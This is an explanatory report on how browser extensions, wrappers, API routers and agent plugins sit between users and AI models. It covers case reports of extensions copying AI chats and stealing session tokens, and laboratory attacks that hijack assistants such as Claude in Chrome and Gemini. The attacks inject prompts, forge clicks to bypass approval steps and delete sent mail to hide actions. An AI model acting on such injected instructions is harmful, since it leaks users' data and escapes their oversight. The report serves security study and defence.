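# Browser extensions, API wrappers and agent plugins between users and AI models

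## What sits between a user and a model, and what it can change

A large language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini takes in text and produces text in reply. It usually runs on computers controlled by its provider, the company that trains or serves the model and sells access to it. Many people never deal with the provider directly. Their messages, or the model's answers, pass through an intermediary, which is software or a service that belongs to someone else.

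A browser extension is an add-on that runs inside the browser and can often read or change the pages a user opens. A wrapper is an app that sends its users' requests to someone else's model, usually adding its developer's instructions. It uses the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to the model. An API router, sometimes called a relay, gateway or proxy, accepts requests for many models and forwards them to providers. A plugin gives new tools or instructions to an agent, which is a model that can take actions as well as answer.

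People have ordinary reasons for using all of these. Without a router, a developer who works with several companies' models needs an account and a key for each, and gets a separate bill from each. OpenRouter, a commercial router, offers one API and one credit balance for all of them, and when one company's servers return an error, it passes the request to the next. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

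Location and payment are also reasons to use an intermediary. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's API is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic does not allow sales in regions it does not support. Some resellers undercut the official price, but OpenRouter charges the providers' list prices plus a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, so its customers pay slightly more for convenience. People more often use extensions and plugins for a feature that the provider's site lacks, such as drafting replies inside an email page.

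### A request on the provider's own site

Suppose a tenant opens a provider's website and asks whether a lease lets the landlord raise the rent. The browser represents the page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The box with the tenant's question is one element, and each paragraph of the answer will be another. When the tenant presses send, code on the page sends the text in the box to the provider over a connection encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS). TLS lets the browser check that it has reached the right server, and it stops anyone on the network between them from reading or altering the traffic.

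The provider puts a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever builds the product, before the tenant's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's website and apps start every conversation with one, which supplies current information and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. The model then answers, and the page's code inserts the answer into the DOM for the tenant to read. The provider has the account, the question and the answer, and the tenant normally can't see the system prompt.

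Two kinds of protection apply to this exchange. The first is safety training, in which the provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably before releasing it. The results are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they are present wherever the model is used. The second is provider-side safeguards, which are everything the provider adds around the weights, including its own system prompt, classifiers that screen requests and answers, age checks and account monitoring. These operate only where the provider has put them, and some exist only on its own site.

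### With a browser extension

An extension works through the page's DOM. Google's *Content scripts* explains that a Chrome extension can run scripts inside a web page that read the page's details, change them and pass information back to the rest of the extension. Chrome runs these scripts in what Google calls an isolated world, which keeps the extension's variables from colliding with the page's. This isolation doesn't shield the page's text from the extension, because the scripts and the page share the DOM.

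Permissions limit which pages an extension can act on. An extension can declare in advance which web addresses its scripts will run on, from a single site to a very wide set, or it can ask for temporary access to the tab the user has open.

Encryption does not help here, because the extension works on text before the browser encrypts it or after the browser decrypts it. It could copy the tenant's question and the answer, add a sentence to the question before it is sent, or delete a warning from the reply. The provider would receive what looks like an ordinary message from the tenant's logged-in session and would have little to distinguish an added sentence from a typed one. Changing the answer after the provider sends it can leave a trace, because the provider's stored copy keeps the original wording, which would appear on another device. Copying leaves no such trace on the page. *Malicious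 GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), an analysis of 29 AI-themed extensions, uses the term "adversary-in-the-browser" for an extension that takes data out of a trusted page in this way.

### With a wrapper

If the tenant uses a housing-advice app instead, the question goes to the app developer's servers. The developer's software adds a system prompt, perhaps telling the model to act as a tenancy adviser, and sends both to the provider's API using the developer's key. The answer returns by the same route.

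The developer can read everything, rewrite the question, cut the answer short, or send the request to a cheaper model than the one the app advertises. The tenant sees only what the app displays. The provider sees the text it receives and which developer account sent it, but has to rely on the developer to identify which part the tenant wrote.

If a wrapper actually calls the model it claims to, the model keeps its safety training, though only experiments can show how well that training holds up under the wrapper's instructions. The system prompt from the provider's consumer app does not carry over; Anthropic notes that updates to its own "do not apply to the Claude API". Some classifiers, which sit outside the model's weights, can still apply to requests that come through a wrapper. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts API requests by risk. An organisation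 that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks.

OpenAI has trouble acting against an individual user of a developer's product because the account belongs to the developer, who may have thousands of users. It therefore invites developers to attach a safety identifier, a stable label for each end user that does not reveal who the user is, so that it can block one person without affecting the rest. The identifier is "recommended but not required". OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also suggests that developers filter content, make users register, test their product against hostile input and have a human review outputs before anyone relies on them. A developer who does none of this gives users the same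 model as the official site with fewer layers around it.

### With an API router

The app's developer may send requests to a router instead of the provider's own API, often by changing only the address in a settings file. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router handles these requests. The router checks the caller's credential, which it issued itself, and picks a provider account from a pool. It then attaches that account's credential, forwards the request and relays the answer as it streams back. It also counts the tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill.

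TLS protects a connection between two ends, and the router is one of them. It decrypts the request on arrival, then opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. An eavesdropper on either connection would learn nothing about the contents, but inside the router the prompt, the answer and any passwords or keys in the traffic exist as plain text while the request lasts. This is how such a router normally works, and it requires no flaw or break-in. The client can verify that it has reached the router, but it has no comparable way to verify that the answer is the one the provider sent. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

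Some alteration is part of the service. Routers convert one company's request format into another's, reuse stored answers and fall back to a different supplier, which OpenRouter describes as happening "transparently to the user". The same access would let an operator change instructions, substitute a cheaper model or edit the reply. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that customers can check little of this. They can inspect the response and the account records, but the router controls the model name and token count shown there. If several intermediaries handled the request, a visible fault would not show which one caused it. Storage is even harder to detect, because a router can keep every conversation and still return perfect answers. Customers have to trust OpenRouter's statement that it does not log prompts or answers unless the user opts in.

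The provider also loses the ability to tell individual users apart. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, requests without a user identifier reach the provider under one account-level identity, so if one end user triggers a block, it can affect everyone on that developer's account. Routers can restore some of this information. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a router that passes the developer's label for each user to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta and keeps it attached when a request falls back from one provider to another.

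Shadow APIs are at the other extreme. Zhang and colleagues use the term for services that resell proprietary models using their own credentials, bypass the provider's regional limits and do not document where requests go. The definition excludes routers that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter. Both kinds of service have the same technical powers, but they differ in what customers can find out and whom customers can hold to account. If a shadow API swaps the model, the advertised model's safety training has no effect on the answer, because that model never received the question.

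### With an agent and a plugin

Suppose finally that the tenant wants an assistant to find the lease in a mailbox and write to the landlord. A model cannot open a mailbox. It can only produce text, which may include a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to do something. This software is the harness, which Anthropic defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness sends the model the tenant's request with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to search the mail for "lease". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness also decides when this loop stops.

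A plugin extends the list of tools. Many plugins follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Such a plugin is an MCP server, and the application that connects to it is the host. The specification treats tools as "arbitrary code execution" and their descriptions as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It requires the host to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce these rules, so the quality of the consent process depends on the host's developers.

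An agent plugin receives what the harness passes to it, perhaps a search term or a document such as the user's lease. Unlike a router, it usually doesn't receive the whole conversation or choose the model. It influences the model through its tool descriptions and results, which both enter the conversation. The model may wrongly treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction from the user, which is prompt injection. The plugin can also act, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. The provider processes the descriptions and results as part of the conversation but can't see what the plugin's operator later does with the lease. The user sees only what the harness displays.

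A router in the path is also more dangerous when the model makes tool calls. Fu and colleagues write the provider's response as a pair, *r* = ⟨*r*_txt, *r*_act⟩, where *r*_txt is the explanation that a person reads and *r*_act is the tool call that the harness carries out. An agent connected directly to the provider receives *r*, but an agent behind a router receives some *r̃*, and only the operator's honesty ensures that the two are equal. An operator could leave a sensible explanation in *r*_txt unchanged and replace *r*_act with a harmful command. The model's safety training can't prevent this, because the change happens after the model has responded. The danger is greatest with coding agents, whose tools run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority, as Xie and colleagues observe.

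### The powers compared

The table sets out what each position allows, whatever the operator's intentions.

| Intermediary | Read | Alter the prompt | Alter the answer | Swap the model | Act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Pages it has permission to reach | Yes, before the page sends it | Yes, as displayed | No, though it can display other text in the answer's place | Yes, on pages it can reach |
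| Wrapper | Everything that passes through the app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through accounts or tools the user has connected |
| API router, including shadow APIs | The full request and response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, by changing tool calls that an agent then runs |
| Plugin | What the harness passes to it | Indirectly, by adding descriptions, instructions or results | Indirectly, through the same text | Not normally | Yes, through its tools |

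How often operators abuse these powers is a separate question, and the available evidence comes from several kinds of study that are easily confused. In a forensic case report, investigators take apart a product they already suspect. They can establish that it collected certain data from its users, but they can't estimate how common such abuse is, because they didn't choose the product at random. A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack works against particular software under particular conditions, but it doesn't show whether anyone has tried the attack outside the laboratory.

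Rates have to be measured in the field, and they depend on what the researchers sampled and what they sent. Liu and colleagues found nine of 428 routers injecting malicious code. Wu and colleagues sent plain stand-alone requests to 20 relays and confirmed no injection in 3,332 screened responses. They see no contradiction, since an attack that waits for an agent's tools or credentials might never fire on such requests, and they warn against pooling the two sets of figures. They also compared the relays' answers with those from the official endpoint, but a difference may come from altered instructions, changed settings or stored responses as well as from a substituted model.

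Fu and colleagues note that counting bad routers also does not show what an agent does with an altered response. They tested this in a controlled experiment, altering responses themselves and recording which actions the coding agents carried out. Such an experiment can isolate cause and effect, but it cannot measure how many people's routers are altering responses in the same way.

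## Case reports of browser extensions that collected AI conversations

The largest published case involves Urban VPN Proxy, an extension that many people installed for reasons unrelated to AI. It is a free virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through other servers to hide where it comes from. In December 2025 Koi, a company that sells tools for vetting browser extensions, reported that Urban VPN Proxy had been copying its users' conversations with AI models for five months.

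Koi used Wings, its automated scanner, to look for extensions that could read AI chats and send them elsewhere. Its researchers found one near the top of the results with 6 million Chrome users, an average rating of 4.7 stars from 58,000 reviews, and a "Featured" badge, which Google gives to selected extensions in the Chrome Web Store. They had expected to find a handful of obscure products.

### Urban VPN Proxy

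The publisher, Urban Cyber Security Inc., added the copying in version 5.5.0, which it released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed an earlier version for its VPN also received the new code. This code contained a separate script for each of eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. Koi puts the number at ten, and CyberInsider repeats that figure, but Koi's list has eight names.

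When a user opened one of these sites, the extension placed the matching script in the page. The script ran as part of the page, outside Chrome's isolated world, and took over the browser functions that the page uses to exchange data with the provider. Every prompt and reply therefore passed through the script before appearing on the screen. The extension then compressed the text, conversation identifiers, timestamps and model name, and sent them to Urban VPN's servers.

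The copying continued when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by disabling or removing the whole extension. *Browser Spy-Ons* (2026), by the antivirus company G DATA, describes the same interception in a later version, 5.10.3, so the finding doesn't depend on Koi alone.

Koi also found identical code in three of the publisher's other products: 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker. All four products were in both the Chrome Web Store and Microsoft's Edge store. The eight listings together showed just over 8 million users, about 7.3 million of them for Urban VPN Proxy.

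### What Urban VPN's users could have known

Urban Cyber Security disclosed the collection in a privacy policy, which The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) dates to 25 June 2025, two weeks before the update. The policy was 6,000 words long, according to Goodin's *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* (2025). Users were more likely to see the consent prompt during setup and the extension's store page, which were both shorter.

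| Text | AI conversations | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Consent prompt | "ChatAI communication" appears in a list with pages visited and "security signals" | The stated purpose is "to provide these protections" |
| Privacy policy | The company collects both prompts and outputs | The company discloses prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and shares browsing data with an affiliate, BiScience |
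| Chrome Web Store page | The data categories are location, web history and website content; an "AI protection" feature checks prompts for personal details | The developer declares that it does not sell data to third parties outside "approved use cases" |

Anyone who read the whole policy would have learned that the company collected prompts and used them for marketing, but the other two texts gave users good reason to think that the extension looked at AI chats only to protect them. The copying ran independently of the protection feature, and Koi found that turning the feature off did not stop it. People who had installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new consent prompt. Newer users saw it but could not use the VPN without accepting the collection. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the collection as "technically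 disclosed" but something most people would never knowingly accept. Malwarebytes sells a competing VPN and advertises it at the end of the article, though its description of the consent prompt matches Koi's.

Goodin, CyberInsider and Infosecurity Magazine all asked the publisher for comment, and none had received an answer when they published. The closest thing to a defence is the company's policy, where it says that it tries to filter out identifiers, de-identifies and aggregates the data, and does not aim to collect personal information. It also concedes that it cannot guarantee to remove everything sensitive. Elsewhere in the policy, it says BiScience works from "this raw data", which is hard to reconcile with de-identification unless the filtering happens first.

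Koi's code analysis traces the conversations only as far as Urban VPN's servers, so it can't show what happened to them afterward. Koi's claim that the company sold them to advertisers is an inference from the policy and BiScience's line of business. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the extension copied the conversations.

The Hacker News reports that the data broker BiScience owns Urban Cyber Security, and that an anonymous researcher accused BiScience in January 2025 of collecting browsing histories under misleading privacy disclosures. The researcher said that BiScience and its partners built features into extensions so that they could claim to need the data, because Google's rules make exceptions for data that an extension's purpose requires. A feature that checks prompts for personal details would give the company the same kind of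 reason to read prompts, although Koi has no direct evidence of why the company built it.

The publisher had been more open about another of its extensions. On that extension's Chrome Web Store page, last updated in May 2024, it said it shared aggregated and anonymised web browsing data with affiliates and business partners for commercial use.

The extensions disappeared from both stores within about a week of Koi's report. Google first removed the badge from the Chrome versions, and their listings were gone by 18 December. The Edge listings were gone by 23 December. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it was investigating, while Google did not immediately respond. Idan Dardikman of Koi pointed out that outsiders cannot tell whether Google removed the Chrome listings or the publisher withdrew them. In March 2026, a user complained in *Security Report* (2026), a thread on a forum for extension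 developers, that Urban VPN was back in the store and that Google was recommending it. The user was relaying a Reddit post, and nobody in the thread confirmed the claim.

### Copies of an AI sidebar

AITOPIA, a legitimate company, makes an extension with about 1 million users that adds a sidebar to any web page for chatting with several models. The company stores these chats on its own servers and discloses this in its privacy policy. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two extensions whose developers copied this sidebar. The copies provided the chat that users expected, but also took their separate conversations on the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites.

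"Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI" had over 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge, and "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more" had over 300,000 users. When a user opened one of the targeted sites, both extensions read the chat from the page's elements. They also recorded the addresses of all open tabs, which can contain search terms or reveal a company's internal systems. They stored the chats and addresses in the browser and sent them to the operators' servers every 30 minutes.

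Users saw a request for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". The developer claimed in the larger extension's privacy policy to collect no personal information and to keep all data in the browser. This disclosure was false, whereas Urban VPN's was hard to find. OX Security also found that uninstalling either extension opened a page offering the other. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, cautions that this may not have happened on every installation.

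Other companies have confirmed the main findings. G DATA examined Smart Sidebar, an extension with over 400,000 users that had the same store ID as the larger copy but a different name. G DATA saw it send a ChatGPT conversation to one of the addresses OX Security had identified. Stripe OLT, a security company, saw signs of data theft in both Chrome and Edge.

Microsoft, whose Defender software monitors computers at many organisations, confirmed that the extensions were active in the systems of more than 20,000 business customers. This is better evidence of use than an extension store's install count, but it doesn't establish how many of those organisations lost confidential information. Microsoft also found that later updates switched collection back on for users who had refused consent. In some cases, AI-driven browsers had downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

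The accounts differ on how much text the extensions took. OX Security says they took complete conversations, while Microsoft describes excerpts and "chat snippets". Either could expose a password or a trade secret, but the difference matters to an organisation trying to work out what it lost.

OX Security reported both extensions to Google on 29 December 2025 and heard the next day that Google was reviewing the matter. When The Hacker News (2026) covered the case in January, the larger extension had lost its badge, but people could still download both. Stripe OLT reports that both later disappeared from the Chrome store.

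### Extensions that took ChatGPT sessions

An extension that copies conversations can capture only those that take place while it is running. In January 2026, the browser security company LayerX described a group of extensions that could also give their operator access to older conversations. When someone logs in to ChatGPT, the browser receives a session token, a temporary credential it sends with each request so that the user does not have to log in again. Anyone else who has the token can use the account in the same way.

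LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* covers 15 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge. The extensions offered small improvements to ChatGPT, such as folders, timestamps and voice downloads. All but one intercepted the user's token as the ChatGPT page sent it to OpenAI, and passed it to an outside server. They didn't need a flaw in ChatGPT to do this. With the token, the operator could open the account's full history and any services the user had connected to it, such as Google Drive, Slack or GitHub.

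The campaign was tiny. LayerX's install counts for the 16 listings add up to 896, with 605 for one extension and none for two others. LayerX grouped the extensions by their shared code, similar icons, simultaneous uploads and common server, and says it published early to stop them before they spread. Its evidence shows that the extensions sent tokens away, but LayerX does not document anyone using a token to enter an account.

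According to SecurityWeek, all 16 extensions were still in the stores on 26 January. Two days later, Malwarebytes' *Malicious Chrome extensions can spy on your ChatGPT chats* (2026) said that Google and Microsoft had been notified, and warned that installed copies might keep running until users removed them. Taking a listing down therefore stops new installations but may do little for existing users.

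### Ad blockers and a prompt optimiser

In early 2026 OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT created demand for ways to remove them. *SecuritySnack* (2026), by DomainTools, a company that tracks internet domains, describes an extension called ChatGPT Ad Blocker that appeared in the Chrome store on 10 February. When DomainTools examined the extension, its ad-blocking function was switched off, but the extension could copy the ChatGPT page and send it to a private channel on Discord, a chat service.

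DomainTools concludes that the extension's main purpose was to steal conversations, but some details in its analysis might also fit a careless tool for reporting unwanted ads, a possibility it does not discuss. Before sending a page, the extension blanked out any piece of text longer than 150 characters, which would remove most of a typical answer but leave short prompts intact. Each message arrived in Discord labeled "New Ad Report Received". Whatever the extension's purpose, users' prompts would have reached the developer. DomainTools does not say how many times the extension was installed.

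On 13 June 2026 MalExt Sentry, a project that tracks malicious extensions, published its findings on Smart Adblocker, with about 80,000 users, and Adblock for Browser, with about 10,000. Both extensions did block ads. According to Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), an automated scanner found the same Google Tag Manager ID, a label that website owners use to manage tracking code, in several extensions. This led the researchers to the two ad blockers, which had different names and servers but the same hidden code.

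Both did what their users wanted, using public lists of advertising addresses. They also intercepted conversations on the same eight services that Urban VPN had targeted, keeping up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each response. They recorded which model the user was talking to and, on five of the services, whether the user was a paying subscriber. Subscription status would be useful for building commercial profiles, and Cyber Security News infers that the operator meant to sell the data, though it identifies no buyer.

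Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats* reports that the extensions asked for consent to "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning AI. The developer declared that the Firefox versions collected no data, which was untrue because their code did the same thing as in Chrome. OffSeq's *PromptSnatcher* reproduces a post in which the finders say they reported the extensions to the Chrome store.

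Two further cases came to light in July. *A fake Perplexity AI Chrome extension was secretly tracking browser searches*, published by Tom's Guide on 2 July, describes an extension that used the name of an AI search company. The extension reportedly tracked browser searches, so it resembles the AITOPIA copies more in its disguise than in the data it took.

The other was Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain, which had about 100,000 users. Its publisher promised to improve people's prompts and show them every change, and its store description, reproduced in ExtScope's *Prompt Optimizer*, calls it "a transparent prompt optimizer". The researcher Jean Marie analyzed the extension. According to 24 Канал's *Chrome SecondBrain тайно похищает чаты ChatGPT и Copilot* (2026), a Russian-language article from a Ukrainian outlet, it copied every message and reply on nine services, including Microsoft 365 Copilot,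 the version that companies use with their own documents and email.

SecondBrain had to read users' prompts to rewrite them, but it also collected the replies, even when the user wasn't using the optimiser. Users could not turn this off. Each time the extension started, it marked consent to collection as given and data protection as off. It encrypted the conversations before sending them, but SecondBrain's servers issued the key, so the company could read everything. The developer had declared in the Chrome store that it collected no user data.

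SecondBrain's *About us* presents the extension as one form of a free service that also runs on the company's website. Unlike the anonymous copies of AITOPIA's sidebar, the extension had a named publisher, which openly ran a product that people could use without it.

G DATA's evidence is weaker for Chat AI, formerly AI Assistant, which it includes among extensions that steal AI conversations. The extension had more than 70,000 users and a "Featured" badge. G DATA reports that it displayed a chat page from a recently registered website and exchanged settings such as the user's name and language with that page. This lets the website's owner control what users see and collect whatever they type there, but it isn't evidence that the extension copied conversations from ChatGPT or any other provider's site.

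### Companies that say they collect conversations

Secure Annex, a company that analyses browser extensions, coined the term "prompt poaching" for the collection of AI chats by extensions. It applies the term to both established businesses and anonymous operators. The Hacker News reports Secure Annex's findings on two extensions: one from the web analytics company Similarweb, with 1 million users, and Stayfocusd, from the analytics company Sensor Tower, with 600,000.

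Similarweb estimates how much traffic websites receive and what visitors do there. Its extension gained the ability to monitor AI conversations in May 2025. In a privacy policy dated 30 December 2025, the company defines "AI Inputs and Outputs" to include prompts, uploaded files such as images and spreadsheets, and the AI tool's results. On 1 January 2026, some seven months after the extension gained this ability, the company added a pop-up stating explicitly that it collects this material to provide "the in-depth analysis of traffic and engagement metrics" that users expect.

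Similarweb's extension uses much the same technical methods as the cases above. Secure Annex found that it either reads the text of the page or intercepts its traffic, as Urban VPN did, and downloads instructions for handling ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Both Similarweb and Urban Cyber Security say in their privacy policies that they do not aim to identify people, that they take steps to filter out identifiers, and that they cannot guarantee to remove all personal data. Similarweb adds that it may collect sensitive data "inadvertently".

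The extensions differ in what users can learn before agreeing. Similarweb discloses the collection in a pop-up and ties it to a product whose stated purpose is measuring web use, whereas a VPN has no such connection with marketing research. Even so, a user who agrees to help measure website traffic may not expect to hand over an attached spreadsheet, and the people named in it have not agreed to the collection. John Tuckner of Secure Annex told The Hacker News that it was unclear whether the practice broke Google's rules, which limit each extension to a single purpose and restrict the code it can load later.

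Tuckner also expects the practice to spread, with marketing companies supplying ready-made collection code to extension developers who want to earn money. BiScience already had such an arrangement for browsing histories. The two ad blockers in the PromptSnatcher case shared a number that Cyber Security News lists as a partner or distributor ID, which might point to a similar arrangement, but MalExt Sentry believes a single operator ran both.

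### Why store review missed them

Seven of the eight Urban listings had a "Featured" badge. So did the larger copy of AITOPIA's sidebar and one of the 16 extensions that took session tokens. Google says its staff review each extension before awarding the badge, and that badged extensions follow its technical best practices. Koi argues that the reviewers of Urban VPN Proxy either did not examine the collection code or saw it and raised no objection.

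A third possibility is that Google awarded the badge before July 2025, after reviewing a version that contained no collection code. An older copy of the Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page, which lists 4 million users, already displays the badge. Google's mistake would then have been leaving the badge in place after the extension changed. Google has not said which explanation is right, and neither Google nor Microsoft answered Goodin's questions about how they choose extensions for the badge.

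Some operators could change what their extensions did without releasing an update. PromptSnatcher's operator used a remote settings file to add Meta AI as a target, although its name did not appear in the extension's own code. ChatGPT Ad Blocker fetched new rules every hour. A reviewer who reads only the files submitted to the store will not see targets or rules that the operator adds later.

The stores' public information also depends on what developers report about their own extensions. SecondBrain and the Firefox versions of the PromptSnatcher extensions carried false declarations that they collected no data. User ratings were no more reliable, because an extension that blocks ads or provides a working VPN can earn good reviews from people who cannot tell that it copies their conversations. None of the published accounts credits a store's own review with discovering the problem. Outside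 researchers found these extensions, usually with automated scanners or by tracing code that several products shared.

### How many people the cases affected

Store figures count installations, so adding them up counts someone with the same extension in Chrome and Edge twice. They also include people who never use an AI service and so have no conversations to copy. Koi's total of over 8 million "affected users" is the number of users whose browsers held the code. A store's current figure also leaves out anyone who removed the extension after it had copied their conversations. A copied chat can also contain information about colleagues, patients or relatives who never installed the extension.

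Incident reports avoid some of these problems. Expel handles security alerts for other businesses, and its *On the radar* mentions several dozen incidents in one month involving Chrome extensions of this kind. Those incidents came from organisations that pay for monitoring, so the figure can't be extended to people using a browser at home.

G DATA cites an estimate that AI-related Chrome extensions had 115 million users in March 2026. The two AITOPIA copies had 900,000 installs, equivalent to about 0.8% of that total. This roughly indicates the size of one campaign, and other extensions may have been collecting conversations undetected. LayerX describes most AI extensions as "completely benign", although it has a commercial interest in people seeing them as dangerous.

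Many of those who found the extensions share that commercial interest. Koi and OX Security both end their reports with an invitation to book a product demonstration, and Microsoft's report includes instructions for using Defender. This gives them a reason to stress the worst consequences. OX Security, for example, lists corporate espionage and identity theft as possible uses of the data but reports no instance of either. The commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt their descriptions of the code, because most of them published the extensions' store IDs, which allow competitors to check the work. Competitors did so for Urban VPN and the AITOPIA copies.

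Search methods also affect which cases become public. Searching for shared code or a repeated tracking label is a good way to find families of extensions, but it could miss a single product with its own code. Examining only extensions that advertise AI features wouldn't help, because roughly nine-tenths of the installs in the cases described here were of Urban's products, the PromptSnatcher ad blockers, Similarweb and Stayfocusd, which people installed for other purposes. To estimate how common the practice is, researchers would have to randomly sample all extensions with permission to read AI sites, then watch what each one sends during a conversation.

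## Laboratory demonstrations of extensions that take over AI assistants

The extensions in those cases mainly copied conversations. An extension that can read a chat page can usually write on it too, and an assistant connected to someone's mail, documents or code may act on what the extension writes. Between July 2025 and September 2026, security researchers built extensions that took over several of the best-known assistants in this way.

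In these experiments, the researchers carried out the attacks with extensions they had written. None reported finding a real victim, so the experiments show only that the attacks were possible.

### Writing in the user's chat box

In July 2025 LayerX published "Man-in-the-Prompt", a method in which an extension enters its own prompts in an assistant's chat box. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX tested the method on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. LayerX published demonstrations for ChatGPT and Gemini.

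In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension prompted ChatGPT from a background tab, sent the answers to an outside log and deleted the chat so that it didn't appear in the user's history. The Gemini demonstration used Google Workspace, Google's suite of mail and office software. Gemini appears there in a side panel and can search everything the user is allowed to open, including files shared by colleagues. LayerX reports that its extension could use the panel to extract emails, contacts and lists of documents, even when the user had closed the panel.

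The extension requested no special permissions, so some security tools that score extensions by the permissions they request would give it a low risk score. It still needed to run a script on the assistant's page. LayerX also names three prompt-management extensions in the Chrome store that read and write prompts as their advertised function, and says they seem legitimate.

Google told LayerX that this was not a software vulnerability, and LayerX agreed that it did not need an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of security flaws. On that view, there was nothing to patch, and browsers still let extensions edit the pages they run on.

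### The Gemini panel in Chrome

On 23 October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a flaw in Gemini Live in Chrome, an assistant panel built into the browser. The panel loads the same Gemini web app that anyone can open in a tab, but Chrome gives the panel extra powers so that Gemini can carry out complex tasks. An extension with a permission that ad blockers commonly use could insert its own code into the app inside the panel and gain those powers.

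Unit 42's extension turned on the camera and microphone without asking, opened files on the computer and took screenshots of other tabs. It could also display a fake page inside the panel, which users would have reason to trust because the panel is part of Chrome. The user only had to open Gemini for the attack to work. Google reproduced the attack and released a fix in early January 2026. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-0628, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

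Unit 42 notes that the same interference with Gemini in an ordinary tab would not count as a flaw, because extensions are meant to change websites. Interfering with the panel is different because of the powers Chrome gives it. This distinction probably explains why Google patched one problem and dismissed the other, but it fits the Workspace panel badly. The browser treats that panel as part of an ordinary web page, yet the panel can search a user's entire mailbox and shared files.

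### ClaudeBleed and the forged click

Claude in Chrome, also called Claude for Chrome, is Anthropic's extension that lets Claude operate websites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic describes it as a beta and offers it to all paying subscribers. On 27 April 2026, LayerX reported that any other extension able to run a script on claude.ai could send instructions to Claude in Chrome, again without special permissions. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

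LayerX made Claude share a Google Drive file called "Top Secret" with an outsider, send an email in the user's name and take source code from a private repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but made Claude ask for approval in its side panel before sensitive actions. This was an improvement, because another extension can't click buttons in the panel. However, users who had chosen the "Act without asking" mode never saw the approval request. LayerX also found a way to start a separate session that skipped approval even for users who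 had kept the default mode, "Ask before acting". Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for its article *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims*.

Anthropic also restricted what outside scripts could request. By the time Manifold Security, another security company, examined version 1.0.72, a script could no longer give Claude arbitrary text and could only start one of nine tasks that Anthropic had written. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. Manifold found that another extension could start them by faking the user's click, because Claude's extension did not check whether a person had clicked.

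The faked click starts a task, but in the default mode the user still has to click a real approval box before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the first mode and 9.6 in the second. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warns that an attacker could go beyond the three reading tasks and have Claude send emails or alter documents.

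Manifold reported its findings on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic then closed the report on the forged click because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". According to The Hacker News (2026), the internal report meant to cover that fix was marked resolved before 9 June, but the outlet unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and confirmed that the code had not changed. There was no patch as of 14 July.

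Manifold also reported that Claude's side panel could start with approvals switched off. In the versions Manifold examined, only Claude's own extension could open the panel this way, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed that report too, arguing that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

### BragJack

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who had publicised the Chrome flaw in March, described similar attacks on four more products. He called the whole set BragJack. The extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic.

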